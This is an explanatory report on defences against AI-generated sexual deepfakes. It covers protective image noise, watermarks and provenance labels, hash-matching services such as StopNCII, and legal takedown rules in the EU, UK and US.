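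Developers of these defences had mostly tested them on harmless edits, such as a new background. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested four of them against nudification. To avoid harming anyone, they used 648 AI-generated pictures of clothed adults, half of men and half of women. They attacked the pictures with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 built for redrawing parts of a picture. Each picture had 11 masks, each marking an area for the model to redraw.

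PhotoGuard disrupts the step in which the model compresses the photograph, and DiffusionGuard causes errors in the first step of noise removal. AdvPaint interferes with the layers that relate parts of the picture to one another and to the prompt. DiffVax uses a trained network to produce the protective noise in one pass. For the first three, the limit ε on the change to each pixel was 16/255, about 6 per cent of the range of pixel values. DiffVax had no fixed limit and could leave visible noise.

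The main measure, DefenseScore, starts from a sexualisation score S between 0 and 2. A picture gets one point if software detects an exposed body part and up to one more for the amount of bare skin. DefenseScore is 1 − S/2, so 1 means no nudity. These are the average scores for versions of the defences designed to protect the body:

| Defence | Redrawn area exactly as the defence assumed | Slightly larger | Larger | Much larger |
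|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

An unprotected photograph scores 0.49 in the first column because the attack often failed even without protection. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored lower, so the protected photographs led to more sexualised results than the originals. AdvPaint worked very well, but only when it had been designed for exactly the area the attacker redrew. Owners can't know that area in advance, and common editing software enlarges it by default.

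AdvPaint scored 0.28, compared with 0.11 for an unprotected photograph with the same enlarged area, so it helped a little. Qiwei and colleagues describe 0.28 as below the unprotected baseline, but that baseline, 0.49, is for a different area. An offender can also try again, so a defence that spoils only some attempts mainly delays him.

The researchers also measured how natural the results looked and how recognisable the person was. PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint often made the face much harder to match with the original, but the researchers don't count this as protection because the offender still has the original photograph. Earlier studies had mostly measured how much a defence changed the edited picture pixel by pixel. Two standard measures of this kind barely correlated with DefenseScore (−0.16 and −0.18), so good results on them are almost no evidence that a defence protects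 against nudification.

Real protection is probably weaker than these scores suggest. The noise sometimes made the software miss bare skin, which raises a defence's score. Nudify services use various models, many of them newer, and noise designed for one model tends to work less well on others. Ordinary image processing can also weaken the noise. BODYBENCH didn't cover defences meant to stop people from training add-ons on someone's photographs.

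### The burden on potential victims

Protective noise requires the person at risk to treat every picture she posts before anyone misuses it, and friends, schools and employers would have to do the same with their pictures of her. An offender needs only one usable picture, so even a small failure rate matters. Suppose a defence protected 90% of photographs, far more than any tested defence managed under realistic conditions, and that its failures were independent. An offender with ten treated photographs would still have a 65% chance of finding at least one usable.

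Social networks could remove much of this work by adding the noise automatically when users upload pictures. DiffVax would suit this better than a method that needs hundreds of steps per photograph, because it takes a single pass, but it was among the weakest defences once the redrawn area changed.

Neither approach does much to protect photographs that are already public. Someone can replace the pictures on her own profile, but not the copies that other people have saved or posted. An offender can also save a protected photograph and wait for a model on which its noise doesn't work.

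## Watermarks and provenance labels

Watermarks and provenance metadata can help someone who comes across a picture later tell that AI made it, and sometimes which company's tool was used, but they can't prevent anyone from making a sexual deepfake. Companies developed both mainly to counter deception, and the EU now requires generators on its market to mark their output.

### How Google's SynthID works

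Google announced its image watermark, SynthID, in August 2023 and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with it by October 2025. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of neural networks: an encoder that slightly changes a picture's pixels, and a decoder that checks whether a picture contains that change. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator.

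Developers train the two networks, an encoder and a decoder, together. The encoder marks a picture, the software crops, compresses or recolours the marked copy, and the decoder has to detect the mark. The decoder also sees unmarked pictures, so that it learns not to raise false alarms. Developers limit how different the marked picture may look from the original, because a stronger mark would survive more editing but people would start to see it.

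The mark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or the business customer behind a picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

### The arithmetic of detection

Many watermark detectors read *n* bits from a picture and count how many match the message that the generator embeds. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches with probability one half, like a coin toss, so about *n*/2 bits match, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2.

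An unmarked picture matches about 68 of 136 bits by chance on average, with a standard deviation of √136/2, or 5.83. A result of 100 matches is (100 − 68)/5.83, or about 5.5 standard deviations above that average, and an unmarked picture has about a one in 50 million chance of matching at least that many bits.

This probability is the false-positive rate of a detector that requires 100 matches. Requiring only 87 would detect more damaged marks, but about 0.07% of unmarked pictures would also pass. A platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would then wrongly flag about 700,000, compared with about 20 at the stricter cut-off. In Google's tests, SynthID-O's decoder still read about 89% of the bits correctly after the harshest combinations of edits. That would give about 122 matches on average, well above both cut-offs, though some pictures would have far fewer.

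Tracing a picture to one of many possible sources is harder than detecting a watermark. If a generator gave each of a million accounts its own random 136-bit code, the chance that an unmarked picture matched at least one code in 100 or more bits would be about 2%. An investigator would need a stricter cut-off than 100 bits before accusing anyone.

The coin-toss model also underestimates false alarms, because the bits that decoders read from unmarked pictures aren't independent, fair tosses. If the 136 bits came in 68 identical pairs, 100 matches would occur by chance in about one in 15,000 unmarked pictures instead of one in 50 million. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the false-positive rate directly, by running the decoder on a large set of pictures known to be unmarked and counting how many score at least as high as the picture in question. If none of 9,999 does, the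 estimated probability of a false alarm is at most one in 10,000.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An image generator that follows the standard writes a record of how it made the picture and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it. Forging a valid signature without the secret key is practically impossible, so a valid record is stronger evidence than a watermark.

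Provenance metadata is easy to lose. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig note in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) that social networks often strip it automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Anyone can also remove it on purpose. Missing metadata therefore doesn't show where a picture came from, and most pictures that reach a victim through a messaging app or a repost could well have lost theirs.

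### Everyday edits and deliberate attacks

Watermarks hold up well against ordinary editing. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of common edit, such as cropping, filters and compression, to 10,000 photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O's decoder recognised 99.98% of the marked pictures, and 99.72% with each edit at its most severe. The best of the seven rival versions reached 90.62% and 83.37% respectively. Google was testing its own product, and used the partner version rather than the one in its own services, but the gap is large.

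*Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports how well four academic watermarks (Gaussian-Shading, ROBIN, RingID and Zodiac) could be detected after a deliberate removal attack. The measure is the probability that a marked picture scores higher on the detector than an unmarked one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This probability fell below 0.1 for all four, so the attacked pictures usually scored lower than unmarked ones.

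The same work reports that a forger with a single marked picture could make unmarked pictures pass as marked almost every time. SynthID was not one of the four. Its developers tried to make such attacks difficult but concede that perfect security is impossible. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of watermarks, reports that relatively simple manipulation removes some marks, and that an influential earlier benchmark had tested only three watermarks.

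An offender could add a forged AI mark to a real intimate photograph. The victim might then struggle to convince the police that he had shared a genuine picture of her, and investigators might waste time on a company whose tool he never used.

### How many generators and platforms use marks

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 popular image generators, making at least two pictures with each, one of them a plain request for a deepfake. They found machine-readable marks in pictures from 19 of the 50 (38%):

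| Type of generator | Tested | Marked at least some pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Companies running their own model | 10 | 8 |
| Apps and sites that use another company's model through a paid connection | 15 | 6 |
| Open models on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps and sites that don't disclose their model | 15 | 3 |

Of the 19, 14 marked all their pictures and five marked only some. Twelve used metadata, but only five of those followed the C2PA standard. Eight used an invisible watermark, including one that used both methods. The researchers could detect a watermark only if its maker had published a detector, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

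Only four generators always put a visible label on the picture. Another five did so unless the user opted out or paid.

Marks were most common among large companies that also tend to refuse sexual requests, and rarer among services that give offenders more freedom. None of the 50 came from a search for nudify tools, whose operators have little reason to help anyone identify their pictures. A site's operator can also leave out a watermark that the model's developer provides. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supply watermarking software for their widely used open-weight models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark in pictures from many services built on those models.

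There is less evidence about platforms, and much of it comes from companies' own announcements. According to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), Meta uses visible and invisible marks across its services, along with C2PA labels. Gowal and colleagues report that Meta promised in 2024 to show C2PA information to users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. That promise doesn't show what share of marked pictures reach the platforms with a readable mark and are then labelled.

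### What a mark can do for a victim

A mark helps most when the harm depends on people believing the picture is real. Someone being blackmailed with a faked nude, or whose employer or parents think one is genuine, could show them the result of a detection tool. However, a mark shows only that a picture went through a particular tool. A real intimate photograph whose background was changed with AI could carry the same mark as a complete fabrication.

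A watermark that identified the tool could also help investigators, who can rarely tell which service an offender used without his devices. They would know which company to ask for records, and the company might be able to connect the picture to an account. Watermarks could help even more against nudify sites that secretly use a large company's model. If the watermark also identified the business customer, the company could find the site behind a reported picture and cut it off. This works only if the company marks pictures made through its paid API, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that companies which mark pictures in their own apps don't always mark those made through customers' services.

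Platforms could use marks to sort uploads, for example by sending AI-generated nudity to a moderator before it appears. The moderator couldn't tell from the mark whether the person shown was real or had consented. An adult performer's AI-edited picture of herself and a sexual deepfake of a schoolteacher could carry identical marks.

Platforms could probably catch only a small proportion of sexual deepfakes by checking for watermarks or provenance labels, because every step has to work. Suppose that a quarter of these images come from generators that mark them, 90% of the marks survive, and half of the images go to a platform that checks. Platforms would then recognise about 11% of the images. These figures are invented, and the first, which matters most, may be too high because open-weight models are popular among people who make sexual deepfakes.

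### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The EU's ban on nudify systems took effect the same day (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers that don't mark their output face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

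The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain that the aim is to reduce deception, impersonation, fraud and manipulation. That focus leaves several gaps for sexual deepfakes:

- The Act separately requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes visibly. A private individual who posts one on social media has no such duty, although the tool's provider must still mark it.
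- Platforms that only host other people's pictures don't have to keep or check the marks. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to.
- Complete open-source systems must mark their output, but the duty doesn't cover a model on its own. Someone who publishes model files for others to download need not build in a watermark.

The Commission adds that marking a picture doesn't make it lawful, so a nudify site can't defend itself by watermarking its output.

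Enforcement will be difficult. The duty applies to foreign providers that offer their systems in the EU, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found an EU address for only three of the 40 providers they picked from search results and app listings. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), which is mainly about text, objects that the law does not require a common test of marks or an independent audit. It also objects that companies may control the only tools for detecting their own marks.

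A voluntary code of practice gives some of the detail. The law firm Slaughter and May says it generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique meets the legal standard. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, signatories must use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also avoid removing marks from pictures that users upload for editing, and offer the public a free way to check for their marks. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detection systems work together, so that a person checking a picture doesn't have to try every company's tool. This would help victims, who seldom know which tool an offender used. However, free public detection also lets attackers check whether they have removed a mark.

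By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs (European Commission, 2026). The published list didn't include xAI, Stability AI or Alibaba, whose models feature heavily in the evidence on sexual deepfakes. All three must still obey the law where it covers them, and xAI and Stability AI already marked pictures from their own services in the 2025 tests.

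### Whether marking is the right answer to this harm

Supporters of marking AI images argue that it makes the images easier to authenticate and their makers easier to hold accountable. They also say it works best when everyone does it, which is a reason to make it compulsory. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* lists the goals that governments share in promoting it: fighting misinformation, protecting intellectual property and strengthening trust in digital content. Preventing sexual abuse isn't among them, but accountability would be useful there too, because people might not make an abusive image if they knew it could be traced to their account.

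Qiwei and colleagues think watermarks and provenance labels are misdirected when the harm falls on the person shown rather than on a deceived viewer. During the surge of Grok images on X, Grok's own account publicly posted millions of sexualised pictures, so viewers already knew that AI had made them and which company's tool was responsible. X could also see who had requested each one. A perfect watermark would have added no information until the pictures left the site, and it would not have made the women in them any less exposed.

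The argument for tracing is stronger, but it depends on offenders using services that both mark pictures and keep records. Offenders who run a model on their own computers do neither. Marking is therefore worth having for the minority of cases where it would help to prove that a picture is fake or link it to an account, and it costs little once the law requires it for other reasons. It would do harm if platforms treated a label as a substitute for removing the picture. EU lawmakers don't seem to rely on marking to prevent sexual deepfakes. Regulation 2026/1744 gives examples of safeguards that could keep a system from producing them, including refusal training, content filters and abuse detection, but not marking.

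## Sharing hashes of known images

Unlike a watermark check, hash matching works no matter which tool made the picture, because software calculates the hash from the picture itself. But it only works if someone has already added the picture's hash to a list.

Two services keep lists of hashes for victims. StopNCII, which the charity SWGfL launched in December 2021, is for adults. Take It Down, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US, covers sexual images of people under 18. It is separate from the American law of the same name, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove reported images.

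### From the victim's phone to the platform

A victim selects pictures or videos on her device. As *How StopNCII.org Works* explains, software on the device calculates a hash of each one and sends only the hash. She receives a case number, which she can use with a PIN to check on the case later. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which search their services for matches and remove those that break their rules on intimate images. A company that checks pictures during upload can block a match before anyone sees it.

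StopNCII's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, limits the service to people who appear in the picture, were adults when it was made and still have a copy. The picture must show them nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act. Requiring a copy excludes many victims of sexual deepfakes, who may only have heard about the picture from a friend.

Take It Down works in much the same way. For *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues inspected the site's code and confirmed that it calculates hashes on the user's device. The site uses PDQ, a hashing method that Facebook released in 2019.

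Both services have grown quickly. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that by November 2025 StopNCII had supported over 785,000 cases and its list covered two million images, 97% more than a year earlier. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 130,000 submissions to Take It Down in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. Hawkes and colleagues give 89,000 hashes for 2023, and the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* gives 166,000 for 2024. The growth may reflect more abuse or more publicity, and neither service reports how many of the listed images are AI-made.

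### How PDQ compares two pictures

PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits. It shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns of light and dark. Each bit represents one of the broader patterns and is 1 if that pattern's strength is above the median, and 0 otherwise. Resizing or compressing a picture mostly affects fine detail, so nearly all the bits stay the same.

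To compare two pictures, a platform counts the positions where their hashes differ. If the pictures are unrelated and the bits are independent, the coin-toss arithmetic used for watermarks applies, and the hashes differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The PDQ documentation quoted on the software site pkg.go.dev recommends treating two hashes as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer. That is about 12 standard deviations below the average, and under these assumptions the chance of two unrelated pictures matching is about one in 10³⁷. A platform that compared a billion uploads a day with two million listed hashes would make 2 × 10¹⁵ comparisons a day and could expect no chance matches.

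As with watermarks, the bits aren't independent, because photographs have a lot in common, such as a person in the middle of the frame or light from above. If the 256 bits came in 64 groups of four identical bits, the average difference would still be 128, but the chance of a coincidental match would rise to about one in 26 billion, and the same platform would get about 76,000 false matches a day. This grouping is invented, but it shows why platforms have to measure false matches on real pictures. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, and its documentation recommends discarding hashes of pictures with too little detail.

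The threshold is a compromise between precision (the share of matches that are correct) and recall (the share of copies that the system finds). Accepting 50 differing bits would catch more altered copies but also produce more false matches. These are most likely between pictures with a similar layout, such as two from the same photo shoot, one stolen and one published legally.

Hash matching finds fewer copies of an image once they have been edited. According to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), PDQ handles compression and resizing but not cropping and several other ordinary edits. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which companies use to find child abuse images, had trouble with resizing as well. Apple's NeuralHash was the most robust of the three. Cropping moves everything in the frame, which changes the broad patterns that PDQ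 records. People often crop pictures for ordinary reasons, so platforms will miss some copies even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Platforms can reduce the problem by adding the hash of each altered copy they find to the list.

Videos can be even harder to match. The UK's code of practice lets platforms use cryptographic hashes for video where their list doesn't support perceptual ones. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, so it finds only exact copies.

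### Why new deepfakes get through

A hash identifies one picture and contains no record of who is in it. The hashes of two sexual deepfakes of the same woman in different poses are likely to differ in about as many bits as the hashes of pictures of two strangers. Matching can therefore stop copies of a listed picture, but not the first upload of an unlisted one.

Suppose an offender makes ten pictures from one profile photograph and the victim has copies of only two. If she adds the hashes of those two to the shared list, participating platforms can block copies of them, but not the other eight or the new ones he can generate in seconds. Adding the profile photograph's hash wouldn't help, because the fakes have different hashes.

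Hash matching blocks only images already on the list, which is a much bigger problem with AI-generated images than with real ones. If a man has 20 intimate photographs of his former partner and she has copies, she can add them all to the list, and he will have nothing new to post on participating sites. With an AI generator, he can keep making new images that aren't on the list.

Matching is still useful when one fake spreads widely, for example around a school, because listing one hash can block many copies. It can also help a blackmail victim who has been sent the fake, since she can list its hash before the blackmailer posts it.

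Many victims can't add pictures to a hash list because they don't know the pictures exist. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, two women whose partners raped and filmed them while they were unconscious object that victims still have to find the pictures themselves. Their cases involved real footage, but the same problem arises with a deepfake that circulates in a closed group. SWGfL wants platforms and charities to add hashes of deepfakes they have confirmed, which would stop later copies even if the victim never learned of the first.

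### Which services take part

StopNCII had 15 partner platforms in autumn 2025. SWGfL names Facebook, TikTok, Reddit, Pornhub and Microsoft's search engine Bing among them. Google has joined too, according to Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*, and Bluesky was one of the latest additions. Take It Down's partners include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and several adult sites.

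Joining StopNCII takes fairly little work. OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, needed about 80 hours of engineering time to connect and spends four or five hours a month on maintenance. *Integrating StopNCII.org Into Your Platform*, a guide from the Free Speech Coalition, the American adult industry's trade body, encourages other sites to join.

A site that exists to trade in abusive pictures has no such reason to join, however easy joining is. Search engines partly make up for this by removing pictures from their results, which makes them harder to find even if the site keeps them up.

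Voluntary schemes also leave out many ordinary companies. NCMEC keeps a separate list of more than 12.1 million hashes of child abuse material, and its staff review each picture or video at least three times before listing it. Only 78 companies used that list at the end of 2025, although more than 2,000 were registered to report such material to NCMEC. Some of the others may use different lists or host few images. Still, a voluntary list of adult images is unlikely to attract more companies than a checked list of material that is illegal to possess.

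The UK now puts legal pressure on platforms to match hashes. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, covers three kinds of service with a high risk of intimate image abuse: pornography sites, file-sharing services and any service with more than 700,000 monthly UK users. It also covers large services at medium risk, and a parallel code covers large search engines. The measures came into force on 30 September 2026. A platform can use another method, but Ofcom (2026) says it must prove that the method works equally well. Fines for breaking the underlying duties can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

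Early results are mixed. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into two unnamed adult services. Several of the 25 were connecting to StopNCII, and others had blocked UK visitors instead. A site that blocks UK visitors complies with British law, but a British victim's picture stays online for visitors from other countries.

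The code's matching measure covers only content that users share publicly, not the private messages and group chats where many of the offenders in the Australian interviews shared their deepfakes. If a messaging service uses end-to-end encryption, its servers can't read the pictures, so they can't compare them with a list of known images.

### Counting matches

StopNCII's operator counted 37,772 confirmed matches from about 1.85 million hashes by the end of August 2025, or roughly one match for every 49 hashes. This ratio is hard to interpret because one hash can match many times and most listed pictures may never have reached a participating platform. Some people list a picture only because they fear someone will share it, and for them no match is the best outcome.

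Counts of matched images depend heavily on definitions. Microsoft reported that by August 2024 it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing through StopNCII, seven times the total that StopNCII reported for all its partners a year later. A search engine may count every copy it finds on the web, while StopNCII's total probably includes only matches that partners confirm and report back. Such figures can't reliably be added together or compared.

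NCMEC's report doesn't include the number of matches or removals for Take It Down. StopNCII's home page mentions a removal rate of over 90%, but that figure is for SWGfL's Revenge Porn Helpline, not for hash matching.

The IWF publishes more useful figures for child abuse images because they include the number of files checked. According to the IWF's *Image Intercept*, a tool for smaller platforms, companies checked 12,607,541 images and videos against its list in 2025 and confirmed 16,339 matches, about one in 770. These figures show how common known abuse images were among the files checked, but not how many abuse images the tool missed.

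Suppose, for illustration, that people post sexual deepfakes 5,000 times in a month. Of these posts, 2,000 are copies of listed pictures on participating platforms, 1,000 are copies of listed pictures elsewhere, and 2,000 are new pictures that nobody has listed. If the platforms block 1,500 of the first group, matching has stopped 75% of the posts it could have stopped, but only 30% of all posts. Readers cannot calculate either percentage if a platform publishes only the number of uploads it blocked.

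No independent study appears to have measured either percentage for StopNCII or Take It Down. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) says evidence suggests matching is effective at detecting intimate images shared without consent. That is plausible for copies of listed images, but Ofcom aims to reduce abuse on these services, and a count of matches can't show a reduction.

Auditors could measure the 75% directly. With the platforms' agreement, they could add harmless test pictures to the hash list, upload exact and edited copies from ordinary accounts, and count how many the platforms blocked. Estimating the 30% would require regular samples of public posts, including posts on sites that don't take part.

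Platforms in the UK will have some of the necessary data. Under the code, they should review their settings at least every six months and keep a written record, but they aren't asked to publish it. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) says that proper checks are likely to include looking at pictures the technology missed, such as those users reported. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner, who represents victims in England and Wales, calls in *DAC Response to Ofcom Additional Safety Measures Consultation* (2025) for platforms to publish auditable data on effectiveness, including their detection thresholds.

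### Rebuilding a picture from its hash

NCMEC told users of its Take It Down service that nobody could recreate their images from the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues tested this by training an image generator on 1,000 photographs of celebrities' faces paired with their hashes, which took about 86 hours on a graphics processor from 2015. When they gave the generator hashes of other faces, it produced approximations that often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 but got no reply.

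Measurements by Hawkes and colleagues suggest that PDQ hashes leak much less than the example pictures imply. The rebuilt pictures were on average 54.8% similar to the originals when measured with PDQ itself, so the two hashes differed in about 116 of 256 bits, compared with 128 for unrelated pictures. Even the best rebuilt picture differed in 78 bits, far above the matching threshold of 31. Two unrelated pictures would also score about 50%, which weakens the researchers' argument that such a score means they had recovered half of the image's features. Other measures gave higher scores, such as 66% with a simpler hash, though similarly framed portraits might score well on that one anyway.

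A hash of 256 bits can't contain a photograph of several million bits, so the generator fills in the rest from what it has learned about faces in general. NCMEC's assurance was still too strong, because a rough likeness could matter to someone a list is meant to protect. Hawkes and colleagues tested only faces, and they think better hardware and more training data would bring the results closer to the originals.

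They propose a cryptographic method called private set intersection. The victim's software would supply a few hashes, the platform would supply the hashes of everything it stores, and the platform would learn only which hashes appear in both sets. Hashes of pictures that never reached the platform would stay secret. They knew of no existing protocol that suited sets of such unequal size with an outside organisation as intermediary, and planned to design one. Standard versions find only identical hashes, so a practical system would also have to handle near matches.

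Until then, Hawkes and colleagues advise people to list only pictures that are already online or that they have serious reason to think someone will soon post. For someone being blackmailed, the risk of a stranger obtaining the hash and reconstructing a blurry likeness is probably much smaller than the risk of the blackmailer posting the picture.

### Wrongful listing and control of the lists

StopNCII never sees the pictures, so it can't check that a hash comes from an intimate image of the person who submitted it. Someone could submit hashes of a performer's legal photographs to damage her business, or of a news picture to suppress it. SWGfL, which runs StopNCII and charges partners to take part, says that users are asked to confirm that they are in the picture and that the picture is intimate, that partners can mark false matches for one another, and that it has no evidence of malicious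 use. Nobody outside SWGfL has audited the list.

The UK code tackles this by distinguishing verified hashes, which someone has checked against the picture, from unverified ones. When an unverified hash first produces a match, the platform should review the picture before deciding whether it is illegal. It may then remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system. If it finds that the listed picture isn't abusive, it should also try to have the hash removed from the list. A match with a harmless picture that resembles the listed one doesn't justify removing the hash, since the listed picture may still be abusive.

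This review delays removal when a picture is spreading fast and requires a stranger to look at the victim's picture. Small sites may also lack moderators, so SWGfL is adding a label for hashes that a platform or trusted charity has confirmed. The delay seems worth it for a first match, because a wrongful listing could otherwise remove a legal picture from every participating site.

Critics also fear that governments or hackers could add hashes of other kinds of images to a list, since nobody can tell from a hash what the image shows. According to Hawkes and colleagues, this objection helped defeat Apple's 2021 plan to check photos on users' devices for known child abuse images before they reached its cloud storage. Apple later said it couldn't build the system without endangering users' security and privacy.

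The objection is weaker for lists that platforms use on public posts. A moderator who reviews a match sees the picture and would notice that a political cartoon wasn't a nude, but a system that scans private files and reports matches automatically might have no such check. This protection depends on platforms reviewing first matches. Regular outside audits of a sample of removed pictures would test whether they do, without requiring StopNCII to collect the originals.

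## Reporting an image and having it removed

Hash matching stops only copies of pictures that someone has already listed. When a new sexual deepfake appears on a website, the victim or someone helping her usually has to find it and ask the site to take it down. Until May 2026, federal law let American sites decide how to handle these requests, unless the victim could claim that the picture infringed copyright.

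### Fifty test images on X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of request on X. They generated nude pictures of five invented women and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts. They reported the posts from five accounts under X's policy against non-consensual nudity, writing as the woman shown, and the posts from the other five as breaches of copyright.

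X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, the fastest after about 13. It removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity in the three weeks that the researchers watched. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright but took no action against those reported for nudity, although its nudity policy calls for immediate and permanent suspension.

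X took down all the pictures of any one woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals were not separate decisions and the sample is smaller than it looks. But the result is very unlikely to be chance. If X had been going to act against five of the ten accounts regardless of how they were reported, the chance that those would be exactly the five reported for copyright is one in 252. It is less clear how far the result applies to other companies, or to pictures that attract more attention than the test posts, which averaged about eight views each.

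In a pretest, reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove another copy, even when the same account had posted both.

### Why copyright worked, and why it is a poor substitute

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, an American site can be liable for infringement if it doesn't promptly remove material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects sites from civil liability for most other things that users post. In 2024 X therefore faced much more legal risk from ignoring the copyright reports than from ignoring the others, which is probably why it treated them so differently.

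Most victims can't rely on copyright, though, because it normally belongs to whoever took the picture. With real intimate images, that may be the abuser. A woman may own the copyright in a selfie that someone turned into a sexual deepfake, but usually not in a school portrait or a friend's snapshot. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, add that the claimant has to give her legal name, address and contact details, which go to the person who posted the picture. This would be a serious risk for a woman whose stalker doesn't know where she lives.

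Copyright notices also work much less well outside the big platforms. The same study followed 70,502 reported links from 1,564 notices. Only 4% were gone from the host sites within 48 hours, and more than half were still up after 60 days. Most of these notices came from performers protecting commercial material, so they may not be typical of private victims' requests. In the non-commercial cases, the sites people reported most often were small. Many hosts are outside the US and have little reason to fear an American lawsuit. X and these sites received notices under the same law, so a legal duty to remove pictures seems to work mainly on companies that have something to lose by ignoring it.

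### Victims' experience of reporting

In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 American adults between April and August 2025 about reporting intimate images of themselves. Three were able to stop reporting within hours, seven needed between several months and three years, two were still reporting, and one gave no figure. The three who stopped within hours were all under 18 at the time. This is weak evidence that platforms act faster on images of children, because there were only three such cases and the latest was from 2018.

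The most common complaint was that platforms replied late or not at all. One woman's photograph stayed on Tumblr for two weeks while other people downloaded and reposted it. She objected in particular that platforms leave a reported picture visible while they review it. Another participant filled in Google's removal form four to six times because the sites kept putting the photographs back up. Each time, the participant had to find the pictures again and take screenshots.

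Some people could no longer report abuse because of steps they had taken to protect themselves. One woman blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening her on Reddit, and then couldn't report him there. On Discord, she deleted his messages and so lost the evidence she needed for a report. Discord's moderators later banned her for several days for "teen self-endangerment". Her quickest help came from a teenage volunteer who ran one of the chat groups and removed the man within a few hours.

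These 13 people are not a fair sample of victims. The researchers looked for people who had got at least some way through reporting, which left out those who gave up before they started. They recruited partly through an advocacy organisation, which probably brought in more of the long and difficult cases. Many of the cases involved real photographs, but the forms and delays would be the same for a deepfake.

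### The 48-hour rule

Section 3 of the Take It Down Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces it. According to a warning letter the FTC (2026) sent on 20 May, the duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for users' content, including messages, or publish or host non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Services in the second group are covered even if they choose all the abusive images themselves.

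In *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the law firm Orrick lists what a valid request must contain:

- the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for her; an electronic signature is enough
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a short statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is non-consensual
- contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and any "known identical copies". Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

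For victims of sexual deepfakes this is a clear improvement on copyright, because the right belongs to the person in the picture, no matter who took or generated it. However, the act requires "reasonable efforts" to find only identical copies, and Orrick points out that nobody knows exactly what that means. A cropped copy may not count as identical, and a new deepfake made from the same photograph doesn't, so the rule has the same gap as hash lists.

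### Enforcement up to December 2026

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 large platforms in the week before the law's deadline. Its reporters found some way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. For five of the 16, they found no form that worked without an account, though two of those companies said they would accept reports from people without accounts starting 19 May. A victim may not use the site where the picture is, and may not want to join it. She may also have trouble finding the form, because advertisements for paid removal services can push official forms down the search results, according to a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech.

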